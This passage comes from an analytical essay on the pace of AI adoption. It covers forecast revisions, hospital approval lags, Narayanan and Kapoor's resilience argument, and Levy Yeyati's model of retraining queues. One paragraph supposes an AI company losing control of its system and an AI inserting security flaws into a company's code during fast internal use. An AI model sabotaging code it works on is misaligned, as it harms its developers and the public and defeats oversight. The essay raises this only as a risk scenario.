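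Capability forecasts also change quickly. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks a group of forecasters. Only one of them moved to an earlier date over 2025, but everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 did so.

The table is based on the assumption that better AI would face the same lags as today's tools. Whether it would is the main open question about adoption. *Lab vs. Life* raises the possibility that AI could adapt itself to a job, whereas earlier technologies required people to reorganise the work. That could shorten software integration and training, which took months in the NHS projects. A more capable program could also fill in a hospital's data-protection forms, but it couldn't approve them. Better AI might therefore spread mostly through tools that clinicians choose themselves, which need few approvals.

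### Harm that needs no professional user

If doctors and judges adopt AI slowly, faults in the tools they use will reach the public slowly too. Their slow adoption does not protect the public from a criminal who uses AI for fraud or hacking, or from an AI company that loses control of its own system.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in the essay that AI's risks come mainly from deployment, so the speed of technical progress matters less. But an AI company deploys its models when it uses them internally, which it can do very quickly. Patel cites Anthropic's report that its model Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. If Claude's share follows an S-curve, that pace would take it from 10% to 90% in about seven months. An AI that inserted security flaws into a company's code could do serious damage before any hospital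 considered buying it.

Some capability forecasts concern only AI companies' internal use of AI. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) describes a milestone called the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. A company could reach this milestone while doctors and judges were still using AI much as they do now.

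Friction could even increase the risk from outsiders, because a hospital may need several approvals before it can use AI to defend itself, while criminals can use AI to attack it without waiting for approval.

Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, which means preparing institutions to withstand and recover from harm, rather than relying on slow adoption alone for safety. They also think people can control AI without first solving the problem of giving it the right values. In their guide, they describe their economic and safety arguments as largely separate, so a reader can accept one and doubt the other. They acknowledge that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

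### Adoption faster than workers can adjust

The speed of deployment can matter even when AI works perfectly. Levy Yeyati's model fixes the amount of work that AI eventually takes over and varies only how quickly this happens. Workers who lose their jobs need retraining, but instructors and places are limited. If too many workers need retraining at once, the wait grows and some leave the labour force for good, for example by retiring or going onto disability benefits.

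The share of the workforce displaced each year is īκa(1 − a), where ī is the share of work that AI eventually takes over, κ is the speed of adoption, and a is the fraction of eventual adoption reached so far. It peaks at īκ/4, when adoption is half complete. Levy Yeyati compares a transition that takes 14.6 years to go from 10% to 90% of eventual adoption with one that takes 4.4 years. Both displace the same total number of workers, but the peak is about 2.6% of the workforce a year in the slower transition and 8.7% in the faster one. If the retraining system can handle 2.6% of the workforce a year, the share of displaced workers who permanently leave the labour force rises from 8% in the slower transition to 26% in the faster one.

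Faster adoption also raises productivity sooner. In the model, this outweighs the costs only if going from initial to full adoption raises labour productivity by at least 7.2%. This threshold assumes that the free time of people who stop working has some value. If only market output is counted, the gain has to be at least 12%.

Firms may still automate too early because they don't bear the cost of longer retraining queues. In the slower transition, displacing one more worker at the peak costs others in the queue the equivalent of 1.29 years of average earnings.

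In Levy Yeyati's model, unlike Gans's, delay is useful even if nobody learns anything about AI during it. But this result depends on AI displacing many workers, which hasn't happened in radiology. Professional resistance would also be a poor source of that delay, because it is strongest in licensed professions such as medicine. Office clerks and call-centre staff may need more time to retrain, but they have much less power to slow adoption.
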